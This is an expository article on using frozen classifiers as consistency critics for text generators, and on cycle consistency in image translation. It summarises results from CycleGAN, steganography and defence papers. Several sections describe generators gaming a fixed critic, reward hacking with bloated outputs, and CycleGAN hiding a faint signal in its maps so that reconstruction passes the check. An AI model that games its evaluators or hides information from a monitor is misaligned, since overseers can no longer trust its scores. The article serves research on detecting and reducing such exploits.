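# A frozen classifier as consistency critic for generated text, and the cycle-consistency idea behind it

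## What a frozen classifier checks in generated text

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as film reviews into "positive" and "negative", or radiology reports by the diseases they mention. Researchers sometimes use one to help train a text generator. They train the classifier on labelled, human-written text, stop updating it, and then run this frozen classifier on the generator's output. If the category it assigns differs from the one the text should have had, the difference becomes an error signal for the generator. A classifier used this way is a consistency critic, a model that scores whether generated output agrees with its source or with an intended label. The method borrows from cycle consistency, the requirement in image translation that a picture converted into another style should convert back into the original.

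### One pass through the loop

Nguyen, Nie and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Generation of Accurate & Fluent Medical X-ray Reports*, built a loop of this kind for radiology reports. The source is a set of chest X-rays plus the patient's clinical history, with a known label for each disease topic, such as positive or negative for pneumonia. The generator writes a report from this source. A classifier called the interpreter, trained on radiologists' own reports, then estimates the label for every topic from the generated report. Training adjusts the generator to reduce the error between these estimates and the known labels, but leaves the interpreter unchanged. Sun, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EIR*, reused the same frozen interpreter in a newer report generator.

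Lee, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Content Preservation in Text Style Transfer Using Reverse Attention*, trained a generator to turn positive reviews into negative ones and the reverse. They had no paired examples for it to imitate, so they used a frozen sentiment classifier to provide the training signal. For example, their system rewrote "I love this place, the service is always great!" as "I avoid this place, the service is always horrible!"

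For any text, the classifier outputs a predicted probability for each label, and the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the intended label is "negative" and that an early, half-hearted rewrite gets a probability of 0.2 for "negative" and 0.8 for "positive". The usual error measure is the cross-entropy loss. With one correct label, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to that label:

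loss = −ln p(intended label | text)

The loss here is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. If a later rewrite gets 0.9 for "negative", the loss falls to −ln 0.9 = 0.105. A probability of 0.01 would give a loss of 4.61, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss by less than 0.1, so the generator reduces its loss most by fixing texts that the classifier confidently puts in the wrong category. Nguyen and colleagues average this loss over disease topics. A report that gets 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 for the correct states of three topics would have a loss of about 0.61, nearly all of it from the third.

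The loss is then used to update the generator's weights, the very large number of adjustable values that determine its behaviour. Gradient training calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The update changes the generator rather than the current sentence, so the next attempt at this review, and at others like it, comes out differently. The correction is stronger when the classifier gives the intended label a lower probability. If that label is "negative", the gradient at the classifier's raw score for it has size 0.8 when the probability is 0.2, and 0.1 when it is 0.9. The calculation runs backwards through the classifier to reach the generator, with a workaround because words are discrete. It uses the classifier's weights but leaves them unchanged, which is what "frozen" means.

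A frozen classifier differs from a discriminator, which is trained alongside the generator to tell generated examples from real ones. A discriminator can accept any realistic review, even a positive one when a negative one was requested. The literature uses the term loosely, though. *Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) uses "discriminator" for a model that predicts a sentence's sentiment or tense, which makes it a classifier, but one that continues to be trained.

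Lee and colleagues also note that their task is conceptually similar to an adversarial attack. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier mislabels it, typically through a change that a human reader would think irrelevant. The resemblance is uncomfortably close, because training the generator also involves searching for edits that flip the label. In a good rewrite the meaning flips too, but the formula does not measure meaning, so a quirk of wording that lowers −ln p is rewarded just as a real change in meaning is. Researchers call exploiting such quirks gaming the critic.

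### Three checks that go by the name of consistency

Papers use "consistency" for at least three comparisons. Passing one of them implies little about the others.

The *intended-label check* compares the text with a label that somebody specified. Lee and colleagues' sentiment loss does exactly this. The X-ray interpreter does too, because the label in Nguyen and colleagues' formula is the ground truth, although they describe comparing the generated report with the output of the module that classifies the X-ray. During training, the generator also receives the true labels as part of its input, so the interpreter tests whether the report conveys the labels the generator was given. After training, the generator uses the image classifier's predictions instead. If that classifier misses a pneumonia, a report that follows its predictions will miss it too, but will still be consistent in this sense.

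The *label-preservation check* compares the output with its source, and nobody needs to know the right answer. It comes from work on images. Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues (2017), in *CyCADA*, translated pictures from one visual domain to another and required a fixed classifier to give each picture the same label afterwards as before. *PRISM* (2026) applies the rule to microscope images of tissue, with a frozen diagnosis classifier h, a source image x and its translation x̂:

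loss = cross-entropy( h(x̂), the most probable label in h(x) )

The target is the label the classifier itself assigns to the source. If it misclassifies a malignant sample as benign, the loss rewards a translation that looks benign. The target also discards the classifier's uncertainty, so a source that gets 0.6 for "benign" and 0.4 for "malignant" simply yields the target "benign". Hoffman and colleagues acknowledged this by calling their classifier a "noisy labeler".

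*Transplant Then Regenerate* (2025), which describes a method for producing extra training texts by rewriting existing ones, shows how noisy such a judge can be on text. A language model labels each rewritten text, and the score is the share of its labels that match the original's. On the original texts themselves, the match was 95% for SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, but only 67.5% for TREC, a set of questions sorted by type. If a rewriting method scored 65% on TREC, the mismatches would therefore mostly reflect the judge's mistakes rather than labels changed by the rewriting. The paper uses this score for measurement, not training, but a generator trained against such a judge would inherit the same noise.

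The *internal-agreement check* compares two parts of a single text. In a radiology report, the Findings section describes what is visible and the Impression section gives the conclusions. *RadHiera* (Du, Yang and Li, 2025) uses a frozen classifier to identify the conditions stated as present in each of these sections of a generated report. The generator gets a reward (a score that training tries to raise) of 1 if every condition identified in the Impression is also identified in the Findings, and 0 otherwise.

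That formula uses neither the X-ray nor the radiologist's report. A generated report scores 1 even if it describes a nonexistent pneumonia in the Findings and repeats it in the Impression. It also scores 1 if its Impression names no condition, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Du and colleagues combine this agreement reward with an intended-label reward, which compares the generated Impression with the radiologist's and gives extra weight to dangerous conditions. When they removed one reward at a time on the chest X-ray collection MIMIC-CXR, the rate of internal agreement fell from 0.851 to 0.821 without the agreement reward, and to 0.789 without the intended-label reward. The intended-label reward therefore improved agreement more than the agreement reward did. This is one ablation on one dataset, but the result makes sense, since two accurate descriptions of the same chest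 can hardly contradict each other.

Checks of internal agreement also appear outside medicine. The survey *Exploring Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2020) describes a storytelling system in which a pretrained language model scores how well the generated sentences cohere. *CLSGen* (2026) presents a model that outputs a label with an explanation, and reports that a judge model found the two in conflict in at most 4.9% of the readable outputs. This low rate supports the explanations only to the extent that the labels are right.

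### Why researchers freeze the classifier, and what it costs

The classifier is frozen mainly to give the generator a fixed target. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns language models for chemistry, freezes its judge model on the grounds that a changing target could destabilise training. Freezing also makes the results easier to interpret, because if only the generator changes, a rise in the score can't be due to a more lenient judge.

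A frozen classifier is also cheaper to maintain. The diagnosis classifier in *PRISM* needs labelled data only for its initial training. Keeping a classifier up to date would mean paying people to label the generator's new output every time its style shifted.

Hu and colleagues need very little labelled data because they alternate between training the generator and training the classifier, which learns partly from the generator's own sentences. Each of these sentences is given the label that was requested, even if it doesn't fit. If the generator answers a request for "negative" with something bland, the classifier is trained slightly towards treating bland text as negative. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these examples are noisy and add a term to the loss to limit the damage. With only 250 labelled sentences, the output matched the requested sentiment 70.7% of the time, against 85.1%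 with 2,837, according to a separate classifier that took no part in the training. A frozen classifier needs more labels at the start, but it cannot learn the generator's mistakes because it is not trained on the generator's output.

A frozen classifier's mistakes also stay fixed throughout the generator's training. If it treats the word "cheap" as negative in every context, each update pushes the generator towards that error. Meanwhile, the generator's text moves away from the human text on which the classifier was accurate.

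How quickly this does harm seems to vary a lot. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a generator to imitate a stronger model, and compares a frozen discriminator with one that keeps training alongside the generator. After about 300 steps, the generator was exploiting the frozen discriminator with bloated answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words). Training with the updated discriminator stayed stable for thousands of steps. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), however, reports that a frozen critic's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones showed no significant trend over 310 steps, at least in the runs that stayed healthy. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a frozen reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the generator's true accuracy for all 100 steps of training. Both encouraging results come from short runs, and the 100-step one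 ends well before the point at which the imitation experiment went wrong. Their critics also judge whether an answer is correct, which is a richer question than whether a review is negative. A good critic can evidently stay frozen for a while without doing harm, but these results do not settle how long a simple label classifier can.

### What the labels leave out

Even if the classifier never made a mistake, the loss would depend only on the label probabilities it assigns to the text, so two texts with the same probabilities would get the same loss, however much they differ otherwise. For example, "The service is horrible" would get a low loss from a sentiment classifier as the negative rewrite of any review, even a film review.

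Real systems lose content in this way. In a comparison printed by Lee and colleagues, an earlier system turns "Everyone is always super friendly and helpful" into "Now i 'm not sure how to be". The rewrite no longer mentions the staff, and a positive/negative label cannot show that. This is why the classifier's term is only one of four in Lee and colleagues' loss. The other three push the generator to keep the content, for instance by penalising it when the original cannot be recovered from the rewrite. Those three would not be enough alone, because copying the input unchanged gives perfect overlap with the original but reaches the target sentiment only 2.2% of the time.

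Omissions are more serious in medicine. Nguyen and colleagues list as a limitation that their model does not explicitly consider where a disease is, left or right, top or bottom. A report that puts a pneumonia in the wrong lung can therefore pass the interpreter's check. More detailed labels would catch that error, but the check would still miss anything the new labels didn't cover.

Bing and Shao (2026) report an extreme case in *The Illusion of Control*. In the systems they studied, a short list of numbers called the concept code steers the generator, and small classifiers predict attributes such as sentiment, cuisine and tense directly from the code. Bing and Shao adjusted the code until those classifiers predicted the requested attributes, then generated text from it. The result was either repetitive loops or fluent prose on some other subject. Independent classifiers applied to the text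 found the right attributes 41% to 47% of the time, compared with 42.5% for guessing, and a judge model accepted none of 20 samples as fluent reviews. The classifiers used to adjust the code did not take the text as input, so this setup is one step removed from a critic that reads finished sentences. Such a critic might well have given the loops a low score, but it would have had no basis for penalizing text that had the right attributes and was otherwise poor.

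Bing and Shao noticed the collapse because they never used the system's own classifiers to evaluate it. Lee and colleagues took a similar precaution by training a separate classifier and using it only for evaluation. It labelled human-written Yelp reviews with 97.8% accuracy. But it had the same architecture as the classifier inside the loop and was trained on the same reviews, differing only in its random starting weights, so the two are likely to share any errors that come from those reviews.

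## Cycle consistency in image-to-image translation

A label classifier checks only whether the output falls into the right category. Cycle consistency is a much stricter test, because the entire source must be recoverable from the output, down to the individual pixel. A wrong translation can still pass, and in CycleGAN, the best-known system of this kind, the reconstruction relied largely on a signal too faint for people to see.

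### Round trips before 2017

Translators use back-translation to check a translation their client cannot read. One person translates the text, a second translates it back without seeing the original, and differences between the original and the back-translation point to possible errors. Brislin (1970), in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, studied the technique with 94 bilinguals from the University of Guam, who translated or back-translated six essays across ten languages.

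Brislin also warned that a back-translation can match the original even when the translation is bad. Both translators may follow the same convention, such as always exchanging "amigo" and "friend", although the words are not equivalent. The second translator may be good at guessing what a clumsy sentence meant. Or the first may have kept the grammar of the source language, which makes the text easy to translate back but of little use to someone who speaks only the target language.

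In medical imaging, the same idea helps with registration, the task of aligning two scans so that each anatomical point has the same coordinates in both. *Consistent image registration* (Christensen and Johnson, 2001) jointly estimated the transformations from scan A to scan B and from B to A, and required them to be consistent with each other. It also constrained the image to deform like an elastic material. On magnetic resonance and X-ray tomography images, combining the two constraints aligned scans better than using either alone. Consistency is not enough by itself because two transformations that leave every point in place are perfect inverses but do not align the scans.

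Cycle consistency is simpler in video tracking. *Forward-Backward Error* (Kalal, Mikolajczyk and Matas, 2010) tracks a point forward through a video, then backward in time from where it ended up. If the two paths differ, the tracker has probably lost the point. The paper uses this difference to detect failures and select reliable trajectories.

Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, turned the round trip into a training signal for neural networks. One model translates an English sentence into French and a second translates it back. The first model's reward has two parts:

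reward = 0.005 × naturalness of the French + 0.995 × ln P(original English | French)

The first part comes from a language model that Xia and colleagues trained on French text and then kept fixed, so this system already contained something close to a frozen critic. The second part is the log-probability that the return model assigns to the original sentence. Both translation models learn from the round trip, and the procedure also runs in the other direction, starting from French sentences.

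The method greatly reduced the need for paired data. Xia and colleagues started from models trained on a tenth of their 12 million sentence pairs and measured quality with BLEU, which scores word overlap with human translations. Dual learning raised the French-to-English score from 22.27 to 27.50, level with the 27.49 of an ordinary system trained on all the pairs. The English-to-French score rose from 25.32 to 28.73, still below the ordinary system's 29.92. But Brislin's warning also applies to machines. *Dual Learning* (2020), a theoretical analysis of the method, includes a case in which a wrong translation still translates back into the original sentence, so the round trip does not reveal the error.

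### Why realistic output is not enough

Image-to-image translation converts a picture from one domain into another, for example an aerial photograph into a street map. A network can learn to do this by imitating paired examples, such as a photo and a map of the same place, but often there are no pairs. There are no photographs of the scenes Monet painted, taken as he painted them, and no pictures of the same animal as both a horse and a zebra.

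In March and April 2017, three groups published nearly the same solution. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN. *DualGAN* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) is based directly on dual learning in machine translation. *Learning to Discover Cross-Domain Relations with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2017) introduced DiscoGAN. All three methods train on two collections of pictures, such as aerial photos and maps, with no information about which photo belongs to which map.

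A discriminator can learn from such folders what maps look like in general, and training can then push a generator to produce pictures that the discriminator accepts. But the discriminator never compares a map with the photo it came from. There are six ways to assign three maps to three photos, and each produces the same set of maps. The discriminator would accept all six, although only one is right. More generally, Zhu and colleagues point out that infinitely many mappings give the same distribution of outputs. They also found that training with the discriminator alone often ended in mode collapse, where the generator produces the same picture whatever the input.

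In principle, the cycle requirement rules out mode collapse, because if every photo turned into the same map, a second generator could not work out from that map which photo to restore. In the machine translation experiments, language models scored the naturalness of the output. Yi and colleagues note that comparable pretrained models are hard to obtain for many kinds of image, so the image systems train discriminators from scratch instead.

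### The losses

CycleGAN contains four networks. A generator G turns a photo x into a map, and a second generator F turns a map y into a photo. The discriminator D_Y scores maps and D_X scores photos, with a score near 1 for "real" and near 0 for "generated". The adversarial loss for the photo-to-map direction is

L_GAN(G, D_Y) = average of ln D_Y(y) over real maps + average of ln(1 − D_Y(G(x))) over photos

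Training adjusts D_Y to raise this quantity and G to lower it. If D_Y gives 0.9 to real maps and 0.1 to generated ones, the sum is ln 0.9 + ln 0.9 = −0.21. If G improves until D_Y gives 0.5 to every image, the sum drops to −1.39. The map-to-photo direction has a matching loss with F and D_X.

The cycle-consistency loss compares each picture with what returns from the round trip:

L_cyc = average of ‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ over photos + average of ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁ over maps

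The double bars with the subscript 1 denote the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between corresponding pixel values. A pixel that starts at 200 and comes back as 190 contributes 10. Yi and colleagues prefer this to squared differences because those often lead to blurry pictures. Zhu and colleagues tried replacing the L1 distance with another discriminator, but this did not improve the results.

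The full objective adds the three parts:

L = L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + 10 × L_cyc

With a weight of 10, lowering the cycle loss by 0.1 reduces the total loss as much as lowering an adversarial loss by 1. For training, Zhu and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors to make training more stable. They also trained the discriminators on the last 50 generated images, not just the newest ones, to reduce oscillation. DualGAN uses a different adversarial loss and much larger cycle weights, typically between 100 and 1,000.

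The cycle loss has two terms, one for each direction of translation, because one term alone may not stop different inputs from being mapped to the same output. Kim and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which a network must map points from five clusters into a space with ten. Without any reconstruction loss, points from several clusters ended up in the same place. A reconstruction loss in one direction reduced but did not eliminate the overlap, and some of the ten target clusters received no points. With a loss in each direction, the five groups stayed apart and the generated points covered all ten clusters.

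They then repeated the comparison on rendered images of cars, seen from angles between −75° and 75°. The two simpler systems turned most inputs into cars at one of a few angles. DiscoGAN's output angle followed the input angle closely, but in reverse, so a car turned 60° to one side came out turned 60° to the other. Kim and colleagues count this as a success because the system had found a strong relation between the two collections. However, the cycle loss does not favor the natural mapping over the mirrored one, because mirroring a picture twice restores it.

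The same holds for the three photos and three maps. Whichever of the six assignments G learns, F can learn its inverse, and then both the adversarial and the cycle losses are at their minimum. Cycle consistency excludes mappings that merge different inputs, but it doesn't favour any one of the mappings that keep them apart. When Zhu and colleagues turned Monet's paintings into photographs, daytime scenes often became sunsets, which satisfied both losses equally well. They added an identity loss, which penalises the painting-to-photo generator for changing a picture that is already a photo, and the colours improved. CycleGAN also sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings when labelling street scenes, and Yi and colleagues report that DualGAN may assign pixels to the wrong labels.

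The method still usually finds a sensible mapping, probably in part because of the generators' architecture. DualGAN's generator has shortcuts that carry fine detail from input to output, which suits tasks where objects stay in the same place. When Zhu and colleagues tried to turn dogs into cats, which requires changing their shape, CycleGAN made only minimal changes, and they suspect that their generator design was the cause. A network that can most easily recolour objects without moving them will tend to produce the right map of a place, for reasons that have little to do with the cycle loss.

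### CycleGAN's results

Zhu and colleagues tested realism with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each round, a worker saw a real picture next to a generated one and clicked on the one they thought was real. Each worker did ten practice rounds with feedback, then 40 that counted, and 25 people judged each method. If nobody could tell the pictures apart, workers would choose the generated one about 50% of the time. They chose CycleGAN's output in 26.8% of map-to-photo trials and 23.2% of photo-to-map trials, while the four baselines reached at most 2.1% and 2.6% respectively.

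At a higher resolution, CycleGAN even did slightly better than pix2pix, a system trained on matched pairs. Its photos made from maps fooled the workers 37.5% of the time, against 33.9% for pix2pix, and its maps made from photos fooled them 16.5% of the time, against 8.5%. But these rates measure only realism, because a convincing map of some other town would have fooled the workers just as well.

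CycleGAN's output was, however, less often correct than that of pix2pix. On Cityscapes, a collection of street photos in which people have labelled every pixel as road, car, building and so on, CycleGAN labelled 58% of pixels correctly and pix2pix 85%. In the opposite direction, from label map to photo, a fixed segmentation network recovered the intended label for 52% of pixels in CycleGAN's photos and 71% in pix2pix's. CycleGAN beat every other unpaired method in both directions, so the cycle idea clearly helped to narrow the gap with pix2pix, though it did not close it.

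Zhu and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the objective removed. In the table, pixel accuracy is the share of pixels labeled correctly. Class overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true regions for a class, divided by the area covered by either, averaged over the classes. The forward cycle runs from label map to photo and back, and the backward cycle runs from photo to label map and back.

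| Losses used in training | Labels to photo: pixel accuracy | Labels to photo: class overlap | Photo to labels: pixel accuracy | Photo to labels: class overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle only | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial only | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Adversarial + forward cycle | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Adversarial + backward cycle | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Full objective | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.16 |

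Zhu and colleagues conclude that both kinds of loss are critical. The adversarial loss is, since the cycle loss alone gives very poor results in both directions. The evidence for the cycle loss is more mixed. For photos made from labels, adding both cycles to the adversarial loss raised pixel accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.52, although class overlap improved from 0.08 to 0.11. The forward cycle alone scored higher than the full objective on both measures. These differences are small and reported without error margins, so they may not mean much, but they don't support the idea that the second cycle helps in this direction.

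For labels made from photos, the full objective is clearly best, with more than double the class overlap of adversarial training alone. Pixel accuracy improves much less, from 53% to 58%. The version with only the adversarial loss had collapsed and produced the same label map for every photo, but it still got 53% of the pixels right because street scenes resemble each other, with road at the bottom and buildings at the sides.

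The result for the version with only the backward cycle is harder to explain. It was trained to restore photos from its label maps, yet its labelling accuracy was 1%, far below that of the version with no cycle. Zhu and colleagues report that training with a single cycle was often unstable, and that this version failed to produce images resembling the target domain.

### The signal hidden in the map

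Zhu and colleagues noticed that reconstructed images were often close to the originals, even when one domain contains much more detail than the other, as with aerial photos and maps. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) explained how this was possible. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.

They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it a photo from outside the training set that showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, but the photo reconstructed from that map had the dots back in the right pattern. The same thing happened with nearly every photo they tried, and with models trained on other datasets.

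When Chu and colleagues strongly increased the local contrast of the generated map, fine variations appeared in areas that had looked empty. A real map treated the same way had none. To test whether the restoration depended on these variations, they added random noise to the map and measured how much the restored photo changed, averaging over 50 photos. The change was already close to its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, which is about three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file and too little for anyone to notice in a map. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the restoration, because JPEG compression discards fine detail.

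Smoother noise, which shifts whole neighbouring areas together, had very little effect, even though the streets, blocks and parks that a person sees in the map are mostly such larger areas. Chu and colleagues conclude that most of the information about the photo is in the faint, fine-grained signal, not in the visible map.

To examine how the code works, they also pasted a tree onto a field in a photo, pasted it at a different spot in a second copy, and recorded how the generated map changed each time. When they added both changes to the original map, the restored photo contained both trees. The changes spread far beyond the trees' locations in the map, although the part nearest to a tree was enough to restore it. Adding the same change to a completely different map did not reliably produce a tree. The signal therefore behaves like a sum of small, separate additions as long as the underlying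 picture stays the same, but the same addition may not work in another picture.

The losses favour such a signal because different photos can correspond to the same map. Suppose two photos differ only in the brightness of one roof, which is 50 in the first and 150 in the second. The map does not show roof colour, so both photos should produce the same map, and the return generator F can then produce only one roof for both. Any brightness between 50 and 150 gives errors that add up to 100 levels per roof pixel, an average of 50, and more training cannot reduce that. But if the two maps differ by a single level in the grey patch, F can use that difference to restore each roof correctly, and the error can fall to zero. The discriminator is unlikely to detect one level of grey. A translator that leaves out the roof colour therefore has a permanently higher loss than one that hides it in the map.

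An image has plenty of room for such a signal. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. If each could stay the same or move one level up or down, the image could carry up to about 39 kilobytes of hidden data, roughly the size of a good-quality JPEG of the same picture. A neural network will not come near that limit, but the signal does not require that much data.

Training both generators together makes the problem worse. The cycle loss trains G to produce maps that F can decode, while also training F to decode them better. If a faint trace of the photo survives in the map, F learns to amplify it, which in turn trains G to encode the trace more reliably. Nothing in the objective requires the map's streets and buildings to carry the information. Zhu and colleagues describe their model as two autoencoders, networks that compress an image into an intermediate form and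 then restore it. An autoencoder can encode information in its intermediate form in any way, and here the only restriction is that the intermediate image must pass the discriminator.

Chu and colleagues found evidence of this cooperation by treating it as an adversarial attack. They held the trained map-to-photo generator fixed, started from an arbitrary map, and adjusted its pixels until the generator produced an aerial photo of their choice. This worked for virtually any starting map, and the altered map looked unchanged. As CycleGAN trained, the generator became more susceptible, and smaller alterations were enough to force a chosen photo. They contrast this with earlier attacks on variational autoencoders, another kind of generative model, where the attacker had to make noticeable changes to the input.

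A frozen classifier cannot learn a new code as F did. But freezing does not rule out such exploits, because the attack ran against a fixed network. Chu and colleagues call for caution with any loss that passes one network's output through another, and give discriminators and losses based on pretrained image networks as examples.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the episode in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, as an example of collusion between models and of reward hacking outside reinforcement learning. They write that the generator hides a full-resolution blueprint of the photo instead of learning the intended translation. This goes somewhat further than the original experiments, which did not measure how accurate the maps were. The maps looked realistic and may well have been mostly right. The experiments do establish that an accurate restoration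 is no evidence of an accurate map. This is close to Brislin's third warning, about translations that are easy to reverse because they carry over features of the source.

Two years later, *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) gave evidence that wrong translations can also pass the cycle-consistency check. In one example, a CycleGAN trained to turn frames from the video game GTA V into label maps labelled a car partly as building and partly as tree, then restored the car perfectly.

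### Attempts to remove it

The obvious remedy is to damage the hidden signal before it reaches the return generator. *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs* (Porav, Musat and Newman, 2019) places a denoiser, a network that removes fine-grained noise from images, between the two generators. According to *Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, 2023), the denoiser's weights stay frozen during training, and it acts only on the images used for the cycle loss. Freezing it makes sense because a denoiser trained with the generators could learn to let the signal through.

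Porav and colleagues wanted synthetic night-time pictures to train a network that labels street scenes. The network labelled scenes better when trained on their images than on images from the standard CycleGAN or two other translation systems, MUNIT and DRIT. This comparison tests whether the images are useful for training, but only indirectly whether the signal is gone. The generators might still encode it in a coarser pattern that the fixed denoiser doesn't remove.

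Bashkirova and colleagues measured how much information the translated image hides and tried two defences. One adds random noise to the translated image before the return trip, so the cycle loss becomes ‖F(G(x) + noise) − x‖₁. The noise destroys any faint code, so producing one no longer lowers the loss. The other is a "guess" discriminator, which receives the original and the restored picture in random order and learns to tell which is fake. This pairing is meant to make traces of hidden information easier to find than with an ordinary discriminator, which never sees a real and a generated picture of the same scene.

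Their main measure erases the signal and checks how much the restoration suffers. A proper label map uses only one colour for each class, so they replaced every pixel in the generated map with the nearest of these colours, which removes small variations but keeps the labels. They then compared the error of the restored frame with and without this step. The gap should be near zero for a model that relies only on the labels. They also measured noise sensitivity, which is how much the restored frame changes when they add noise to the translation. Both measures should be low, and label accuracy, averaged over the classes, should be high.

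| Data and model | Label accuracy | Gap after erasing the signal | Noise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA V, CycleGAN | 0.226 | 27.4 | 447 |
| GTA V, with noise | 0.240 | 9.2 | 94 |
| GTA V, with guess discriminator | 0.237 | 11.4 | 213 |
| Google Maps, CycleGAN | 0.233 | 21.8 | 251 |
| Google Maps, with noise | 0.242 | 12.3 | 222 |
| Google Maps, with guess discriminator | 0.241 | 7.5 | 235 |

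The noise defence reduced the gap by two thirds on GTA V, and the guess discriminator reduced it by about the same on Google Maps, though the guess version still hid some information about road markings. The translations improved much less. On GTA V, the noise defence closed about 8% of the difference between plain CycleGAN's accuracy and the 0.404 reached by a system trained on matched pairs. These results are consistent with Chu and colleagues' hope that a network prevented from hiding information would learn more meaningful translations, but the effect is small.

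The comparison on GTA V is also not quite fair, because Bashkirova and colleagues gave the defended models lower cycle weights than the plain CycleGAN. They report that plain CycleGAN translated unreliably with similarly reduced weights, which suggests that the lower weights alone do not explain the gain. For Google Maps, the noise version had the same weights as the original, so the benefit there must come from the noise.

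A model can hide little information and still translate badly. Two other translation systems, UNIT and a version of MUNIT with a cycle loss, had smaller gaps on GTA V than either defended model (6.4 and 2.5), but their label accuracy was only 0.075 and 0.126. The problem also persisted when the two domains were equally rich. In a test with two computer-rendered actors performing the same actions against the same background, every picture had exactly one counterpart, so the model didn't need to hide information. Plain CycleGAN was still about six times as sensitive to noise as the version trained with noise (6.5 against 1.1), and its translation error was higher (32.5 against 22.2). Bashkirova and colleagues found this surprising. Many-to-one translation makes hiding necessary for a perfect restoration, but joint training can apparently lead to a fragile, fine-grained signal even when translation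 is one-to-one.

A gentler option is to weaken the cycle loss. DualGAN had already found that giving it a smaller weight for natural photos than for maps or label images was more effective, and Bashkirova and colleagues recommend a smaller weight for whichever domain contains more detail. Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map an additional channel, a fourth layer of numbers next to red, green and blue, as a legitimate place for information the map cannot show.

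*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to a somewhat different problem. Suppose the maps in the training set carry place names, which no aerial photo contains. The discriminator learns that real maps have names, so the photo-to-map generator starts adding made-up ones. The same pressure can add tumours to healthy people's medical scans. When CycleGAN translates a map to a photo and back, it has to recover the names, so it hides them in the photo.

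StegoGAN makes this hiding explicit. When it translates a map into a photo, a small network called the mask scores each internal feature from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the feature has no counterpart in photos. Only features with a counterpart go into the generated photo. The rest go directly to the generator that restores the map. Noise added to the photo prevents the network from hiding information there. During training, the photo-to-map generator also receives the features without a counterpart from a real map, so it can satisfy the discriminator without making up names. After training, it works without these features and produces maps with no names.

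On French maps, StegoGAN had an average pixel error of 22.5, compared with 27.0 for CycleGAN, and it got 66.1% of pixels within a strict colour tolerance, against CycleGAN's 15.1%. CycleGAN is a weak baseline on the second measure, where the best competing method reached 54.5%. On Google Maps, Wu and colleagues removed all photos showing highways and varied the share of training maps with highways from 0% to 65%. Every other method drew more false highways as the share increased, while StegoGAN drew none. When no training maps had highways, StegoGAN was about as good as CycleGAN, so its advantage is specific to mismatched data.

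In the medical test, the models translated one type of brain scan into another. All the source scans in the training set were of healthy brains, while 60% of the target scans showed tumours. On 335 healthy test cases, CycleGAN produced 21.9 false tumour pixels per 10,000 and StegoGAN produced 1.1. Counted by instance, the false-positive rate was 22.7% for CycleGAN and 4.2% for StegoGAN. A pretrained tumour detector produced these counts, so they also depend on how well the detector handles generated scans.

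On the French maps, the mask caught 81% of the lettering, but only about a quarter of the area it marked was lettering. Versions that applied the mask deeper in the network matched the lettering better but produced less accurate maps. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as having no counterpart is partly subjective, and that someone has to tune how much the mask may hold back. The invented features return if it holds back too little.

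## Fixed networks as judges of preserved meaning

Zhu and colleagues thought that stopping CycleGAN from swapping trees and buildings might require "some form of weak semantic supervision", meaning a little information about what the pictures show. A network that already recognises trees and buildings can supply that information. Researchers first used such networks only to grade finished translations, and later built them into the training loss.

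### The FCN score

Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) introduced pix2pix, the system trained on matched pairs, in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*. One of its tasks was to turn label maps into street photos, which were hard to grade. Comparing a generated photo with the real one pixel by pixel is a poor measure of quality, because a blue car is as good an answer as a red one when the label map specifies only "car".

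Isola and colleagues' FCN score uses a fully convolutional network (FCN), which assigns a class to every pixel of an image. They trained one on real street photos from Cityscapes, ran it on the generated photos, and compared its labels with the label maps those photos were generated from. If the map showed a car on a road, the FCN should label a car on a road in the photo. Zhu and colleagues later used this score to compare CycleGAN's street photos with those of pix2pix.

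The FCN makes mistakes, so even a perfect generator would not score 100%. In Isola and colleagues' test, it got 80% of pixels right on real photos and 66% on pix2pix's photos. A better network raises the maximum achievable score. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis and Semantic Manipulation with Conditional GANs* (2017) used the segmentation network PSPNet, which got 84.3% of pixels right on real photos and 83.8% on photos from the paper's own generator. The gap in class overlap was larger, with 0.69 for real photos and 0.64 for generated ones. The paper treats the score of real photos as the theoretical upper bound, which is reasonable as long as nobody trains a generator on the score. Such a generator might learn to draw cars that the network recognises more easily than real ones.

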